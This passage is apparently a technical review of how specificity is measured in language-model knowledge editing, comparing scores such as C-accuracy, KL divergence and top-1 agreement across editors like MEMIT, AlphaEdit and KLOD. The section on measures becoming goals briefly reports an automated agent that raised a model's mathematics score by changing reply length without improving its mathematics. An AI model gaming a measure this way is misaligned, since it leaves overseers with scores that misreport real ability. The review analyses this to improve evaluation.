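To compare the order of the settings under each measure, Liu and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of items in two rankings and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ items without ties,

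$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, –1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. The unedited model and the five settings make six items, which form 15 pairs. On Llama, KL divergence and top-1 agreement both put all 15 pairs in the same order as the internal shift, so $\tau$ is 1 for both.

C-accuracy orders 14 of the 15 pairs correctly, for a correlation of $(14-1)/15 = 0.87$. In the remaining pair, the strongest setting scores 0.4 points above the unedited model. Liu and colleagues call the correlation of the usual scores weak, but that doesn't describe C-accuracy here. It ranks the settings almost correctly, although its values differ very little between them.

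For T-accuracy on zsRE, the paper reports a $\tau$ of 0.60 but notes that it leaves out the sign. Recalculated from the table, $\tau$ is –0.60, because 12 of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order. The $\tau$ for S-accuracy on zsRE, reported as 0.73, should also be negative. Both scores tended to rise as the editor protected the model less.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the usual scores lack sensitivity because they cover so little of their 100-point scale. That argument is weaker, since multiplying C-accuracy by ten would spread it over more of the scale without adding any information. The movement needs to be compared with chance variation, but their tables don't include error margins. They do report MEMIT's results on zsRE at the usual setting twice, with top-1 agreement of 43.6% and 46.0%, which gives a rough idea of the variation. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu,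 Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by five of the same researchers, reports 45.3%. A spread of two or three points is small next to a fall of more than 50.

### Where C-accuracy follows the change

In the other two models, C-accuracy responds much more clearly to CounterFact edits.

| $\lambda$ | GPT-2 XL: C-accuracy | KL | Top-1 agreement | Qwen2.5-7B: C-accuracy | KL | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
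| Unedited | 77.8% | 0 | 100% | 85.8% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 77.8% | 0.012 | 95.6% | 85.5% | 0.029 | 92.4% |
| 150,000 | 77.7% | 0.314 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 0.398 | 74.5% |
| 15,000 | 73.3% | 0.807 | 63.5% | 73.8% | 0.999 | 61.2% |
| 1,500 | 69.8% | 1.020 | 59.2% | 69.7% | 1.302 | 55.4% |
| 150 | 68.4% | 1.116 | 57.9% | 68.5% | 1.391 | 53.8% |

In Qwen, C-accuracy puts every setting in the right order and drops by 17 points. It has already lost 12 points at the usual setting, so a researcher using it would have noticed the side effects there. In GPT-2 XL the order is also right, apart from a tie, but the score drops late. At a $\lambda$ of 150,000 it has lost only 0.1 points, although the first-ranked token has changed on 22% of the prompts.

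The editor changed these two models more than Llama, but this explains only part of the difference. At a divergence of about 0.4 nats, Qwen lost 4.7 points of C-accuracy and Llama lost 1.6. This is probably because the original object's leads over the edit target differ between the models before editing, so a shift of the same size pushes a different number of prompts past the threshold. A given fall in C-accuracy therefore doesn't correspond to the same amount of change in every model.

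T-accuracy on zsRE is misleading even in Qwen. With $\lambda$ at 1,500, it is 39.1%, half a percentage point above the unedited model's score, but the top-ranked token is the same as before editing on only 5.6% of the questions. T-accuracy falls well below the unedited score only at the weakest setting, where it is 23.9%.

### How much of the agreement is built in

Liu and colleagues judge the scores against the internal shift, which is itself a measure of change. If an edit doesn't alter the layers' outputs for a prompt, the next-token distribution can't change, and KL divergence is zero. As the shift grows, the divergence usually grows too. The close match between the two is therefore partly a result of the study's design, and almost any measure of how much the model's output changed would have done well.

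If specificity means that behaviour on other prompts stays the same, a specificity score should get worse as that behaviour changes more. The experiment tests this, and in Llama, T-accuracy fails and C-accuracy only just passes. The experiment doesn't measure harm, so it can't show that a high divergence is harmful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the preservation strength doesn't fully determine specificity, but they treat it as a reasonable stand-in.

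The internal shift and KL divergence need not agree, because the shift is averaged over keys from Wikipedia text, whereas the divergence is measured on test prompts and depends on all the layers above the edit. On zsRE in Qwen, KL divergence rose to 5.02 nats with $\lambda$ at 1,500 and then fell to 4.76 at 150, although the average internal shift kept growing. The $\tau$ for KL divergence was only 0.73 there, while top-1 agreement still gave a perfect order.

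The tables for this experiment also don't report how many new facts the model learned at each setting. With $\lambda$ at 1.5 million, the preservation term probably kept many edits from succeeding, so the low divergence at that setting doesn't show that stronger protection has no drawback.

### Ten editors side by side

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared ten editors. Eight are locate-and-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE, NAMET, EMMET, AdaEdit and PMET. The other two are WISE, which trains an added memory to store and retrieve new facts, and RLEdit, which trains a second network to generate the weight changes.

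The table gives the results for Llama, ordered by KL divergence on CounterFact. The second column shows how often an edit succeeded, meaning that the edit target became more probable than the original object on the edited prompt.

| Editor | CounterFact: edits that succeed | C-accuracy | KL | Top-1 agreement | zsRE: T-accuracy | KL | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.6% | 0 | 100% |
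| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 0.09 | 97.7% | – | 1.75 | 53.1% |
| RECT | 96.8% | 87.9% | 0.42 | 76.9% | 43.3% | 0.58 | 46.6% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| NAMET | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 43.7% | 0.61 | 44.1% |
| PRUNE | 97.5% | 87.8% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.2% |
| EMMET | 99.8% | 87.3% | 0.54 | 74.4% | 42.7% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 0.63 | 71.2% | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
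| AdaEdit | 99.0% | 84.1% | 1.09 | 62.4% | 48.0% | 2.19 | 13.8% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 1.15 | 61.2% | 47.8% | 2.29 | 13.1% |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 5.62 | 2.6% | 36.7% | 3.51 | 1.7% |

Two entries may be wrong. The January paper lists a T-accuracy of 39.3% for WISE, but *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* gives the same number as WISE's success rate on reworded questions, so it was probably entered in the wrong column. For RLEdit on CounterFact, the two papers report top-1 agreement of 2.57% and 25.7%, so one of them has a misplaced decimal point. RLEdit would still rank last after either correction.

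Liu and colleagues make their case by comparing MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On CounterFact, their C-accuracy differs by only half a point, but AlphaEdit's divergence is almost one and a half times MEMIT's, and it changed the first-ranked token on 29% of the prompts, compared with 23% for MEMIT. On zsRE, AlphaEdit's T-accuracy is two points higher, although it preserved the first token on far fewer questions. Slightly fewer of AlphaEdit's edits also succeeded on both datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's poorer performance to its approximate null space.

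This is a fair reading of the Llama results, but it doesn't describe AlphaEdit in general. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's divergence on CounterFact was again higher than MEMIT's (0.98 against 0.81 nats), but more of its edits succeeded (99.4% against 94.0%), so some of the additional change may come from writing more facts. On zsRE in the same model, the two methods' divergences were nearly equal, and AlphaEdit kept the first-ranked token slightly more often (73.0% against 70.6%).

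The comparison applies its edits in one batch, so it also leaves out sequential editing, the setting in which researchers most often use AlphaEdit. In Huang and colleagues' main test, which applies 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in sequence, AlphaEdit has a Neighborhood Score of 65.6%, compared with 47.4% for MEMIT. Sequential editing can also change the model much more. After 3,000 sequential edits with AlphaEdit, Jeong and colleagues measured a change of 3.5 nats at positions within unrelated CounterFact prompts and 4.8 nats at the positions predicting the answer.

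PMET's results on zsRE show how misleading T-accuracy can be. Its T-accuracy was 47.8%, nine points above the unedited model and the second-highest in the column. Yet the top-ranked token stayed the same on only 13% of the questions, and the divergence was 2.29 nats, nearly four times MEMIT's. AdaEdit, which had the highest T-accuracy, changed the model almost as much. Among the eight locate-and-edit methods, the three with the largest divergence also have the highest T-accuracy.

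### When C-accuracy detects the change

RLEdit severely damaged the model, as shown by its C-accuracy of 49.2% on CounterFact, which is no better than chance at choosing between the right answer and the edit target. T-accuracy on zsRE was only 1.9 points below the unedited model's, even though fewer than 2% of the first-ranked tokens remained first. The result probably reflects poor settings more than the method itself. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* describes RLEdit as highly sensitive to its settings and omits it for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because the researchers couldn't find stable ones.

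C-accuracy also ranks the editors better than the study's argument suggests. On CounterFact in Llama, it puts the nine editors other than WISE in the same order as KL divergence, apart from ties. In Qwen, where Liu and colleagues tested all the editors except RLEdit, the two orders match except for one tie. In GPT-2 XL, the measures agree on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs of editors. A researcher who only wanted to know which editor had changed the model least would usually have picked the same one with either measure. In Llama, though, C-accuracy doesn't show how large the differences are. AlphaEdit and RECT are 0.7 points apart, a gap most readers would dismiss.

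WISE is the exception, and it's not obvious which measure to trust. C-accuracy ranks it below PMET, but its divergence is 0.09 nats, compared with 1.15 for PMET. The divergence is low partly because WISE did little. Only 18% of its edits succeeded, and 7.6% would have passed without any editing. Constrained fine-tuning showed the same pattern in 2023, barely writing the new facts and having little effect on the old ones.

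C-accuracy still fell by 5.9 points, so at least 5.9% of the prompts went from pass to fail. The first-ranked token changed on only 2.3%. If Liu and colleagues used the same prompts for both measures, at least 3.6% of the prompts must have gone from pass to fail while keeping the same first-ranked token. This can happen when the correct answer and the edit target are both improbable. If "Ankara" falls from 0.003 to 0.001 and "Glasgow" rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the prompt fails, but the change adds only about 0.002 nats to the KL divergence. C-accuracy can therefore detect a small rise in the edit target's probability that top-1 agreement misses and that barely affects KL divergence.

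### Do the rankings hold across datasets?

Liu and colleagues argue that the ability to preserve other knowledge is intrinsic to the editor, so a good score should rank editors similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. They compared the two rankings for each score using Kendall's $\tau$.

| Score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | –0.43 |
| C-accuracy on CounterFact, T-accuracy on zsRE | –0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
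| KL divergence | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Top-1 agreement | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Top-10 overlap | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The distribution-based measures are more consistent in all three models. With the usual scores, an editor's rank on one dataset barely predicts its rank on the other.

However, the second row compares C-accuracy with T-accuracy, because C-accuracy can't be computed on zsRE, while every other row uses one measure throughout. The second row's low values could therefore come from the change of measure as much as from any fault in C-accuracy. S-accuracy is the only conventional score compared fairly, and it also does badly, though its scores on zsRE start near zero.

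The ranking appears to include the unedited model as an eleventh editor, because recalculating the Llama values gives the published –0.09 and 0.75 only when it is counted. Its KL divergence is zero on both datasets by definition, so its ten pairs with the real editors always agree. Without it, $\tau$ falls from 0.75 to about 0.70 for KL divergence and rises from –0.09 to about 0.07 for the mixed row, while top-1 agreement stays at 0.97. The gap remains large, so including the unedited model doesn't overturn the conclusion.

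Four of the ten editors, MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT, also have nearly identical results in Llama. On zsRE, their top-1 agreement differs by at most 2.5 points, about as much as MEMIT's own results vary between tables. The ranking among these four probably means little under any measure, so the ten editors provide fewer than ten independent comparisons.

The test's assumption that stable rankings indicate a good measure is also open to question. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), which tested several editors on facts that models get wrong, reports very different locality rankings for different models. Locality also varied by subject. In Llama 3 8B, a method that puts the new fact into the prompt scored near 80% on places but about 50% on art. Liu and colleagues' own KL results vary by model too. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit changed Llama about half as much as PMET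 did, but the two changed Qwen equally. If editors really do behave differently across settings, an accurate score should rank them differently too.

### What the first token reveals on zsRE

Liu and colleagues compute all their distribution-based measures at the first token after the prompt, and they accept that this misses later parts of the answer. Most CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences, so the next token is often the answer itself, but on zsRE it may be only the start of a reply.

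Part of the large shift on zsRE may therefore be a change in how replies begin. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but several of their results suggest it. The 2,000 edits all train the model to follow a question with a bare answer. Before editing, Llama's S-accuracy was only 0.2%, although it had learned about a third of the answers. After editing with PMET, S-accuracy was 9.9%. The model had probably already learned many of these answers and started to give them without an introduction, since the edits are unlikely to have taught it hundreds of unrelated facts. This change would also raise T-accuracy, because the listed answer's first token would more often rank first.

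The top-5 overlap fits this explanation. After MEMIT edits on zsRE, Llama's first-ranked token stayed the same on 46% of the questions, but 67% of its five most probable tokens stayed the same. On many questions, the token that originally ranked first may have dropped only a few places.

For Qwen with $\lambda$ at 1.5 million, the average internal shift was small on both datasets, 0.19 on CounterFact and 0.25 on zsRE, but top-1 agreement was 92% on CounterFact and only 50% on zsRE. The small shift on zsRE was evidently enough to change the first token of half the replies, which would make sense if several openings had nearly equal probabilities before the edit.

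The opposite problem occurs in GPT-J. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* reports top-1 agreement of 99.3% on zsRE after MEMIT edits, but a top-5 overlap of only 63.6%. GPT-J isn't a chat model, and it may begin almost every response with the same formatting token, such as a line break. Top-1 agreement would then be nearly perfect even if the edits had changed the answers.

A change in how replies begin is a change in behaviour on unrelated prompts, so it lowers specificity as Liu and colleagues define it. But it isn't evidence that the model lost the facts. The CounterFact results are better evidence that the answers themselves shifted, and C-accuracy performs best on CounterFact.

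### Follow-ups and partial repeats

*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* applies the same measures to FE, a new way of finding the values that MEMIT writes into each layer. FE works out the target output of the first edited layer and runs the model forward to get the targets for the later ones, whereas ordinary MEMIT divides up the change required at the last edited layer. On zsRE in Llama, FE lowered KL divergence from 0.60 to 0.09 nats and raised top-1 agreement from 45.3% to 75.6%, while the edit success rate rose from 92.6% to 97.6%. Much of the change after ordinary MEMIT edits was therefore avoidable. The paper reuses many of the January results, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

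The closest thing to an independent repeat is in an appendix, where Huang and colleagues measured 200 requests from each dataset. They found the same gap between the two main editors in Llama 3. AlphaEdit's KL divergence was about 1.5 times MEMIT's on both datasets.

Huang and colleagues report top-1 agreement on zsRE of 45.1% for MEMIT and 32.4% for AlphaEdit, each within 0.2 points of the values in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*. The match is surprisingly close, because with one unrelated question per request, a sample of 200 would typically be off by about three points, or two if averaged over three separate samples. The two groups also applied their edits differently. Huang and colleagues don't comment on the match, and until someone explains it, their figures add only limited support.

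*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion. The researchers edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first tested locality with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Most editors scored about the same as the unedited model, and even ROME, which did worst, was only 1.17% lower. Comparing the edited model's outputs with those of the pre-edit model separated the editors much more clearly. The researchers suspected that a few multiple-choice questions per edit were too small a sample to show real differences. The result supports using the pre-edit model as the reference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the questions changed along with the measure.

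## Where the unseen changes occur

After 3,000 CounterFact edits with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning editor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept the top-ranked token it had before editing at only 2% of the answer positions on unrelated prompts. Jeong and colleagues measured this in their study of KLOD. When they trained the model with part of KLOD's objective, most of the tokens that replaced the original top-ranked tokens weren't part of the edit target.

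Jeong and colleagues took 3,000 edits from each of CounterFact and zsRE and applied them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. KLOD and its two closest competitors, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, train a single feed-forward matrix in one layer. All three make 25 passes over the full set of edits in shuffled batches of 100. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced this procedure with LocFT-BF in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, because finishing one edit before starting the next lets later edits overwrite earlier ones. Jeong and colleagues call their setting sequential, but these three editors train on all 3,000 facts together.

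### Which tokens take over

Jeong and colleagues group the changes by comparing the top-ranked token before and after editing at each position of the listed answer, under teacher forcing. A target flip is a change from a token outside the edit target to one inside it. The second group is all other changes of the top token. The table gives both as percentages for Llama, averaged over the 3,000 edits. The "edit term alone" is the part of KLOD's objective that raises the probability of the new answer, without the terms that protect other outputs.

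| Dataset and objective | Top token changed | Target flips | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edit term alone | 97.98 | 18.95 | 79.03 |
| CounterFact, full KLOD | 55.25 | 12.02 | 43.23 |
| zsRE, edit term alone | 49.07 | 0.094 | 48.97 |
| zsRE, full KLOD | 13.53 | 0.050 | 13.48 |

About one change in five was a target flip on CounterFact, compared with about one in 500 on zsRE. This is probably because a neighborhood prompt in CounterFact asks for the same type of answer as the edited prompt, such as a city, so the edit target fits. The specificity questions in zsRE are random, so the edit target rarely fits, as when a year that answers a question about a tank is tried on a question about a strike.

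If the answers are single tokens, a target flip always makes a neighborhood prompt fail the Neighborhood Score, because the edit target is then more probable than every other token, including the original object. The score may miss other changes. For example, if "London" replaces "Paris" as the top token after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the prompt still passes as long as "Paris" remains more probable than the edit target, "Rome".

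Jeong and colleagues don't report the Neighborhood Score. The target flips show only that it was at most about 81% for the model trained with only the edit term. A change this large would probably have lowered the score a lot. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, RLEdit left a similar share of top tokens unchanged, and C-accuracy fell to 49%. The split therefore shows how much change such a score can miss, but it doesn't prove that the score would have missed the damage here.

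The "other" group can also include edit targets from other records, because Jeong and colleagues check each prompt only against the target from its own record, although the model has learned 3,000 new facts. If another record moved a company to London, and the model then completed the Eiffel Tower prompt with "London", that change would count as "other". A change from "the" to "Paris" would also count, though it does little or no damage. The study doesn't separate these cases, so leaked edit targets may account for more than a fifth of the changes on CounterFact.

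### Why fine-tuning moves the other tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which for one answer token $a$ is the negative logarithm of its probability. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, then

$$-\ln P(a) = -z_a + \ln \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

The editor can reduce this loss by raising the score of $a$ or by lowering the scores of the other tokens, and the loss is indifferent between the two. Its slope with respect to each score is

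$$\frac{\partial\,[-\ln P(a)]}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbf 1[v = a],$$

so gradient descent pushes every other token down in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "Lyon" 0.05 and "Rome" 0.01, with the rest spread over many small tokens. One step of size 1 on the scores lowers the score of "Paris" by 0.60 and that of "Lyon" by 0.05, and raises that of "Rome" by 0.99. The probability of "Rome" rises to about 0.036, and the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" fall from 12:1 to 6.9:1. Raising only the score of "Rome", by 1.31, would have given it the same probability and left those odds at 12:1.

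In this simplified picture, small steps make the probabilities of the alternatives more even but can't reverse their order, because two tokens with equal probabilities receive equal pushes. A real editor changes weights, which moves the scores of many tokens together, on unrelated prompts as well as on the edited one. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that in a small model that processes images and text, suppressing an unwanted token promoted the next wrong one in five of six tasks. Lowering about 70 markup tokens raised the score of the space token by 17, which multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged score by about 24 million. These edits changed the last layer, so the numbers may not carry over to fact editing, but they show how strongly the scores can depend on each other.

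Cross-entropy also has no natural stopping point, since the loss keeps falling until the new answer has a probability of 1. Other editors also raise the new answer's probability very high. According to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), ROME raised the probability of its edit targets above 99%, whereas facts the model already knew had probabilities of around 60%. After an edit that credited Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple, "Apple" had a probability of 0.992 and "Microsoft" less than 0.001.

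In *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already tried to limit this excess with a method called OVERTONE. They noticed that an editor overfits some answer tokens long before it has learned others, because the model can often predict "Trump" from "Donald". OVERTONE therefore trains the model's prediction for each token towards a mixture of the new answer and the model's own predictions, and stops training on that token once the prediction is close enough to the mixture.

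In Jeong and colleagues' tests, OVERTONE preserved barely more of the model's original distribution than LocFT-BF. At the answer positions of the edited CounterFact prompts, non-target KL, which leaves out the answer token, was 8.7 nats for OVERTONE and 9.0 for LocFT-BF. This is probably because OVERTONE's mixture uses the model's current predictions, which drift during training, so nothing keeps the model close to its original predictions. However, Jeong and colleagues found no official code for OVERTONE, so they wrote their own version, and they didn't tune it for each model and dataset.

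### KLOD's three terms, and what happens without them

KLOD uses the pre-edit model as a fixed reference. Its training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

The edit term, $L_{\text{odds}}$, raises the new answer until its probability reaches 0.85. For one answer token it is

$$\max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{P(a)}{1-P(a)}\right),$$

and each token of a longer answer has its own threshold. The term is 6.3 for a token at 0.01 and zero for any token at or above 0.85. $L_{\text{nt}}$ is the non-target KL at the answer positions, and $L_{\text{prefix}}$ is the KL divergence over the full vocabulary at positions inside the edited prompt, where no prediction needs to change.

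Stopping early does little by itself. Until it reaches its threshold, the edit term pushes the scores in the same direction as cross-entropy, with the same uneven pressure on "Paris" and "Lyon". Only the strength differs, because the cross-entropy signal shrinks as the answer becomes more probable. The two protective terms therefore have to provide most of the protection, as Jeong and colleagues found when they removed each in turn. The table shows the results for Llama. The rewordings column gives the share of answer tokens that the edited model predicts correctly on reworded prompts.

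| Version | CounterFact: rewordings | Top-1 agreement | zsRE: rewordings | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KLOD | 47.4% | 44.75% | 86.9% | 86.5% |
| Without $L_{\text{prefix}}$ | 52.1% | 41.30% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| Without $L_{\text{nt}}$ | 52.7% | 9.15% | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Edit term alone | 61.7% | 2.02% | 89.3% | 50.9% |
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 55.8% | 1.87% | 89.2% | 51.2% |

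Edits succeeded more than 99% of the time in every row. Without the non-target term, top-1 agreement on unrelated CounterFact prompts falls from 44.75% to 9.15%, but edit success stays at 99.70%, so an edit success score would not reveal the difference.

On zsRE, either protective term recovers most of the loss. Jeong and colleagues suspect that CounterFact depends more on the non-target term because its edit targets are so improbable. They split the edits into quarters by how probable the target was before editing. On CounterFact, adding the non-target term to the edit term raised top-1 agreement by 45.7 points in the quarter with the least probable targets and by 33.3 points in the quarter with the most probable. They found no clear difference between the quarters on zsRE, and they don't treat the pattern as a full explanation.

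The edit threshold becomes useful once the loss includes a protective term. With the non-target term but no prefix term, replacing cross-entropy with the bounded edit term raised top-1 agreement from 26.8% to 41.3%. Presumably, cross-entropy keeps counteracting the non-target term after the edit has succeeded, whereas the bounded term stops contributing, so the non-target term can restore the other tokens' probabilities.

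These results support the idea that uncontrolled shifts in the probabilities of other tokens on the edited prompts cause changes on unrelated prompts. They don't fully isolate that cause, because a penalty on the output distribution also tends to keep the weight change small, and no version limits only the size of that change for comparison.

### Answer positions change most

KL divergence shows where in the text the change occurs. The next table gives divergences, in nats, on unrelated prompts after 3,000 CounterFact edits of Llama. The last column is the average score on five general tests: school mathematics (GSM8K), broad knowledge (MMLU), open questions, the sentiment of film reviews, and translation. UltraEdit computes its weight changes by linear algebra, without training.

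| Editor | KL inside the prompt | KL at the answer | Top-1 agreement | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0 | 100% | 62.11 |
| ROME | 15.1 | 13.9 | 1.0% | 17.52 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.5 | 4.8 | 15.8% | 25.46 |
| UltraEdit | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.4% | 60.80 |
| LocFT-BF | 2.5 | 10.1 | 1.9% | 41.92 |
| OVERTONE | 2.4 | 9.7 | 1.8% | 42.51 |
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.1 | 44.8% | 60.77 |

With LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, the divergence at the answer is about four times that inside the prompt, as expected, since their training applies only to answer tokens. Thousands of the edited prompts end just before a name or a place, and training may make the edited matrix respond to any prompt that ends in the same way. ROME's damage is about equally large everywhere, but ROME is a method for editing single facts, and after 3,000 edits little of the model's original behaviour is left.

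Specificity scores are therefore already computed at the position that changes most, so if a score misses the change, it is because of what the score records there.

UltraEdit's changes, like LocFT-BF's, are spread over most prompts, while KLOD's are concentrated on a minority. UltraEdit's median non-target KL is 3.7 nats and its 99th percentile is 10.0. These figures cover only edited and reworded prompts. Percentiles for the answer positions of unrelated prompts would be the most useful for judging specificity, but Jeong and colleagues don't give them.

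### The price in rewordings

Protecting the old distribution can stop an edit from carrying over where it should. On CounterFact in Llama, KLOD's edits carried over to 47% of rewordings, compared with 56% for LocFT-BF and 58% for OVERTONE. The gap was almost the same across three training runs with different random seeds.

Users can choose a different balance by changing KLOD's target probability threshold. Raising it from 0.85 to 1 brought KLOD to 62% on rewordings, more than either competitor, but lowered top-1 agreement on unrelated prompts from 45% to 19%. Training toward a higher probability evidently helps an edit carry over to rewordings and also causes some of the extra change on unrelated prompts.

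Higher agreement doesn't always come with lower scores on rewordings. In Qwen, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on both CounterFact rewordings (68% against 55%) and top-1 agreement (29% against 8%). On zsRE in Llama, it scored only two or three points lower on rewordings and 35 points higher on agreement. KLOD also kept its lead in agreement with far more edits. After 150,000 zsRE edits, top-1 agreement was around 60% for KLOD, 30% for LocFT-BF and 10% for UltraEdit.

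### Average task scores point both ways

Two editing methods can change the output on unrelated prompts by similar amounts and still differ widely in how much ability the model loses. UltraEdit changed that output almost as much as AlphaEdit did, and had lower top-1 agreement, but it lost one point on the general tests where AlphaEdit lost 37. LocFT-BF and KLOD in the table above do seem to link a large divergence to a loss of ability, since LocFT-BF lost 20 points and KLOD barely more than one.

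Other results from the same study also show a mismatch between task scores and changes in the model's predictions. After zsRE edits, LocFT-BF had changed the top token at almost half the positions on unrelated questions, yet its average task score was 62.10, against 62.11 before editing. On CounterFact, KLOD without the non-target term kept a task score of 60.78, though its top-1 agreement was only 9%. In Qwen, the divergence at the answers to unrelated CounterFact prompts was 1.5 nats for KLOD and 10.7 for LocFT-BF, but their task scores were nearly the same, at 50.5 and 50.1, compared with 54.8 for the unedited model.

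The low score for LocFT-BF on CounterFact is in dispute. Yang and colleagues had reported that 3,000 CounterFact edits with their editor, LocFT-BF, lowered the same Llama model's average only from 57.26 to 57.13. They measured an average of 54.09 for AlphaEdit and 56.85 for UltraEdit. The two groups' results for UltraEdit roughly agree.

Jeong and colleagues say they used the official LocFT-BF code with its published settings, and both groups trained the same matrix. The two groups' scores for the unedited model differ by five points, so their tests can't have been identical. Another possible cause of the conflicting results is that Yang and colleagues add an end marker to every edit target so that the model learns to stop after the answer. A model trained without the marker may keep writing past the answer, which would lower its scores on tests that require a written reply. Until somebody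 explains the conflict, the 20-point loss is weak evidence that a large divergence damages a model.

Yang and colleagues used these general tests instead of a specificity score, which they considered less direct and less rigorous, so they had no measure that could detect the change in top-ranked tokens. LocFT-BF was almost harmless on CounterFact by their test, even though it changed the top-ranked token in almost every case, as measured by top-1 agreement.

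### When the measure becomes the goal

A low KL divergence is weaker evidence of specificity when the editor was trained to lower it. *Edits Without Abilities* describes the general problem with optimizing for a measure. An automated agent that edited a model's weights raised the model's score on a mathematics task by changing the length of its replies, without making it better at mathematics.

KLOD's results on unrelated prompts avoid part of this problem, but those prompts come from the same datasets as the edits and often have the same form. Jeong and colleagues also used 500 separate zsRE edits to choose KLOD's settings, partly by top-1 agreement. The general tests are a more independent check, and KLOD clearly outperforms LocFT-BF on them in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, the disputed one.

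Results on a third dataset, WikiBigEdit, which contains real facts from Wikipedia, also support this. After 3,000 edits, top-1 agreement was 56% for KLOD and 35% for LocFT-BF, though KLOD lost three points on rewordings. Top-1 agreement still measures how far the outputs stayed the same, so the result confirms that KLOD preserves behaviour more broadly but doesn't show that users would notice a better model.

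### Changes in confidence

Some changes affect how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) measures this with the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute it, researchers sort the answers from most to least confident, accept a growing share of the list, and average the error rate of the accepted answers across those shares. The area grows when a model makes more of its mistakes with high confidence.

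After a series of CounterFact edits with a mild form of fine-tuning, the area grew by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for a matched control. The increases were 0.074 and 0.001 with zsRE edits, and 0.090 and 0.004 in a Mistral model. The area would also grow if the model made more mistakes, so the paper lists MMLU scores and perplexity for all 57 edited versions of its Qwen model to let readers check that general ability held steady. Each comparison uses only 66 to 196 test cases, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but in all five comparisons the edited model's area grew at least 19 times as much as the control's.

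## Whether a changed distribution means a damaged model

KL divergence increases with harmless changes in a model's output as well as harmful ones. After an edit, a model may show harmless changes such as opening its replies differently, using a university's short name, or giving a new answer that follows logically from the edited fact. A measured shift in the distribution therefore does not by itself show that the edit did any harm.

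Suppose that someone asks a model where an engineer studied. Before an unrelated edit, the answer starts with "Massachusetts" with a probability of 0.60 and with "MIT" with a probability of 0.20, and the edit swaps the two. The divergence is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.20} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.60} = 0.44 \text{ nats},$$

about the same as the average for MEMIT on CounterFact prompts in Llama 3 (0.43). The user learns the same fact either way. If the other word were "Stanford" instead of "MIT", the swap would again produce 0.44 nats, but the most likely answer would now be wrong. The formula contains only probabilities, so the meaning of the words makes no difference to the result.

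Liu and colleagues use the same two names to criticise exact-match scores, but their KL measure has a similar weakness, since it also registers a switch from one name to the other.

### How well the replies work

One reply is that specificity is about change, whether or not the change does harm. Dutta and colleagues make a similar argument about compressed models. People compress a model to make it cheaper to run and want it to behave as before, so its distance from the original matters even when accuracy stays the same. Likewise, someone who edits one fact wants the model to behave as before on all the others. This argument justifies KL divergence as a measure of specificity, but it doesn't help a user decide whether the edited model is still good enough to use.

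Changes that follow from the edit are easier to deal with, because researchers can leave the affected prompts out of a specificity test. For example, if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model should also name Italy as the museum's country. Neighborhood prompts are about other subjects, so this part of the objection mostly doesn't apply to results on them. One exception is the *Mona Lisa*, which is a different subject from the Louvre but should change location with it.

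Huang and colleagues sort related facts before the edit into those that should change and those that should stay the same. When an athlete changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. On GPT-J, the five editors they tested produced the right new answer for an average of 62.5% of the facts that should change. The editors also turned a right answer into a wrong one for 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same. Averaging divergence over all these facts would have mixed the wanted changes with the unwanted ones.

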